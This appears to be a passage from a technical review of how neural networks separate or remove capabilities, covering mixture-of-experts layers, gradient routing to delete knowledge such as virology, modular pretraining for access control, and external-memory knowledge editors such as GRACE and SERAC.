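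A sparse model may still be a useful guide to a dense one. In one test, the researchers trained the two together, along with a translation between their activations. They changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text, translated that change, and applied it to the dense model. As intended, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with the wrong mark.

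### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model separates computation within some of its layers. Each of these layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers use this design mainly because it saves computation, but it also limits which features can interfere with each other.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, repeated the toy experiments on superposition using mixture-of-experts networks. They compared a single network with six dimensions for 20 features to one that divided the six dimensions among three experts and used one expert per input. The single network represented ten features, and the divided one represented eight. Features could still overlap within an expert, but features in different experts didn't interfere.

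In a larger comparison, dividing the same total width among more experts reduced the number of features per dimension toward one, so interference fell partly because the network stored fewer features. The dense network had a smaller error than the networks divided into experts, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

Large language models show a similar pattern. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested how well a single neuron could identify each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of code. Neurons in experts often did this almost perfectly, and much better than neurons in dense models. The advantage was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token.

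This comparison favors the experts somewhat. The researchers picked the best expert for each concept and counted only the tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. Even when neurons respond to only one concept, it may not be possible to adjust behaviors independently. The five steering vectors for traits such as autonomy and deference, described at the start, came from a mixture-of-experts model, and the behaviors still changed together. All the experts in a layer add their results to the same activation vector, so behaviors can interfere there even if they use different experts.

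### Widening a network until every class has its own direction

Sparse weights and experts change how a network computes as well as how much room it has. Making a network wide enough that nothing has to overlap is a cleaner test. Stevinson and colleagues (2026), cited by Shi and colleagues, connect superposition with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a network misclassify it. As a synthetic control, they widen a network until every class can have its own direction.

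A simple example shows why a layer's width could matter. Suppose a network has ten classes and assigns each activation vector to the class whose direction is closest. In a layer with two dimensions, the ten directions are best separated when they are spaced evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart. If a vector has length 1 and points exactly in its class's direction, an attacker has to move it only 0.31 to reach the border with the next class. In ten dimensions, the directions can all be perpendicular to each other, and the distance grows to 0.71.

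This applies the comparison across widths suggested earlier to attacks instead of side effects. An attack that works just as well in the wide network can't be due to packing.

### Training chosen data into chosen weights

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets a developer decide which weights each example may change. The developer labels some of the training data, and the training program sets the gradients from that data to zero outside a reserved part of the network. If the related capability develops mainly in that part, the developer can later remove the capability by deleting the reserved weights.

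In the first results, deleting the neurons assigned to one topic also considerably damaged performance on other text. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss by 1.69 on specialist biology texts and by 1.94 on general text. The damage was greater on biology only after brief further training on general text and then on two of the biology texts. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on general text.

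A later version avoids much of this damage by also training the rest of the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that the rest doesn't learn to depend on them. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used this version to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was worse at predicting biology articles than a model trained without those articles. Its loss of general knowledge was equivalent to wasting 5% or 6% of the training computation.

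The removal was also hard to undo. The model needed further training on 92 million tokens of biology text to regain its normal performance, compared with 13 million for a model whose biology knowledge was removed after training by a common method.

### Missing and inconsistent labels

Shilov and colleagues' model did worse at biology than the model trained on filtered data, partly because articles on other subjects also contain biology. A filter that removes whole articles leaves this biology in the training data, and the model learns it. With gradient routing, the reserved weights learn some biology from labeled articles and then help predict the biology in unlabeled ones. This leaves fewer errors for the other weights to correct, so they learn less biology. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

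Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

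Absorption doesn't make every design tolerant of labeling errors. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a method that confines each repeated text to its own set of neurons. The method requires a text to have the same label every time it appears, and with 50% noise in the labels, the isolation was much less effective.

The reserved part can also be too small. *LACUNA* (2026) describes models that could store certain personal details only in chosen weights. A model with about 1 billion weights and one with 7 billion both memorized too few of the details when limited to 1% or 2% of their weights, but memorized enough with 5%. The number of weights can't be the whole explanation, because 2% of the larger model is more weights than 5% of the smaller one. Restricting the updates may also have made the details harder to learn.

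### Several removable capabilities

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to several capabilities at once. Its main model has a large shared core and four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 combinations from a single training run.

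The researchers scored each capability by the share of normal training that an ordinary model would need to perform equally well. In a small version trained on children's stories, topics with their module switched on scored 0.95 on average, and stories outside the four topics that had modules scored 0.94. The topic of deadlines still scored 0.61 with its module off, because the core had learned how stories are written. When they increased the number of modules from 4 to 20, the topics that were switched on stayed near normal, the other stories stayed at about 0.88, and removal became only slightly weaker.

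Combining modules also caused little interference. Switching on all four modules in the main model left its virology performance unchanged, even though the researchers had never trained it with all four on. Separately trained add-ons for the same four subjects did interfere when combined, much as merged models do. In a test where half of the training data had no labels, the capabilities meant to be absent scored 0.60 with this method, compared with 0.85 when the researchers left out the labeled data.

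In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to reinforcement learning. Deleting the reserved weights almost eliminated an unintended behavior while preserving the improvement on the intended task.

### Storing changes outside the weights

Separation is most complete when an edit leaves the network's weights unchanged. The editing methods discussed earlier rewrite weights that many facts share. GRACE instead keeps a list of edits outside the model. Each entry contains an activation vector from the edited prompt and a replacement for it. When a new prompt produces an activation within a set distance of a stored one, GRACE substitutes the replacement. The list can grow with every edit, so the width of a layer doesn't limit how many edits a developer can make.

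*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared GRACE with other editors on facts from 25 subject areas. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Related questions" rephrase the fact, reverse it, use other names or combine it with further facts. The last column shows how often answers that should stay the same stayed the same.

| Method | Edited fact | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
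|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.7% | 51.8% | 100% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 51.9% | 99.97% |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| SERAC | 99.0% | 83.7% | 84.3% |
| Edits and examples in the prompt | 93.5% | 89.5% | 80.8% |

GRACE made almost every edit work and affected almost nothing else, and its scores hardly changed as the number of edits grew. But it did no better than the unedited model on related questions. For example, after an edit about the programming style of the language PL/Lua, GPT2-XL answered the edited prompt correctly, but when asked to name a language with that style, it gave the same wrong answer as before.

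It can be hard to set a distance limit that applies an edit to all related questions and no others, because distance between activations doesn't always match how closely two questions are related. Suppose a rephrased question lies at a distance of 3 from the stored activation, a question about a different fact at 4, and a question that needs the new fact as one step in an argument at 6. A limit of 2 excludes both related questions, while any limit high enough to include both also changes the answer about the different fact.

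SERAC also stores edits separately, but it uses a trained classifier to decide whether a question is related to one of them. If so, a small second model answers it. The classifier and second model learn from many examples of edits, which helps SERAC recognize related questions that GRACE misses, but SERAC also changes more answers that should stay the same. When Chen and colleagues trained SERAC on only one subject area at a time, it became much worse at related questions, so its ability to generalize depended on learning from a wide range of edits.

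### The price of separation

When several behaviors rely on the same detector, training examples for one behavior can improve the others. Suppose ten behaviors depend on whether the user is a clinician, and the training data contain 100 relevant examples for each. A shared detector learns from all 1,000 examples, while ten separate detectors learn from 100 each. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of examples, as they often do in statistics, the separate detectors' errors will be about three times as large. Separate detectors let the developer change one behavior without affecting the other nine, but a fault that could be corrected once in a shared detector may need ten corrections.

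Cloud and colleagues found this kind of sharing in a network that compresses images of handwritten digits. When they trained it only on the digits 0 to 4, or only on 5 to 9, the compressed form also worked well for the digits left out of training. They could force the two groups into separate halves of the compressed form, but only by preventing the network from using what the groups have in common.

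An older design called DEMix gives each subject its own experts and has no shared core. Roland and colleagues report that it does poorly when some subjects have much less text than others, because each expert has to learn basic language from its own subject's text. Their own design has a shared core and avoids this problem by letting virology text, for example, update the core half the time. More frequent updates make the model better at virology but make virology harder to remove.

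Even a perfect choice of modules can't separate a capability from knowledge that it needs. When Shilov and colleagues trained a model without Wikipedia's biology articles, it was also worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They kept all of those articles in the training data and used the same amount of computation, so the model had missed something about those subjects that it would have learned from the biology articles.
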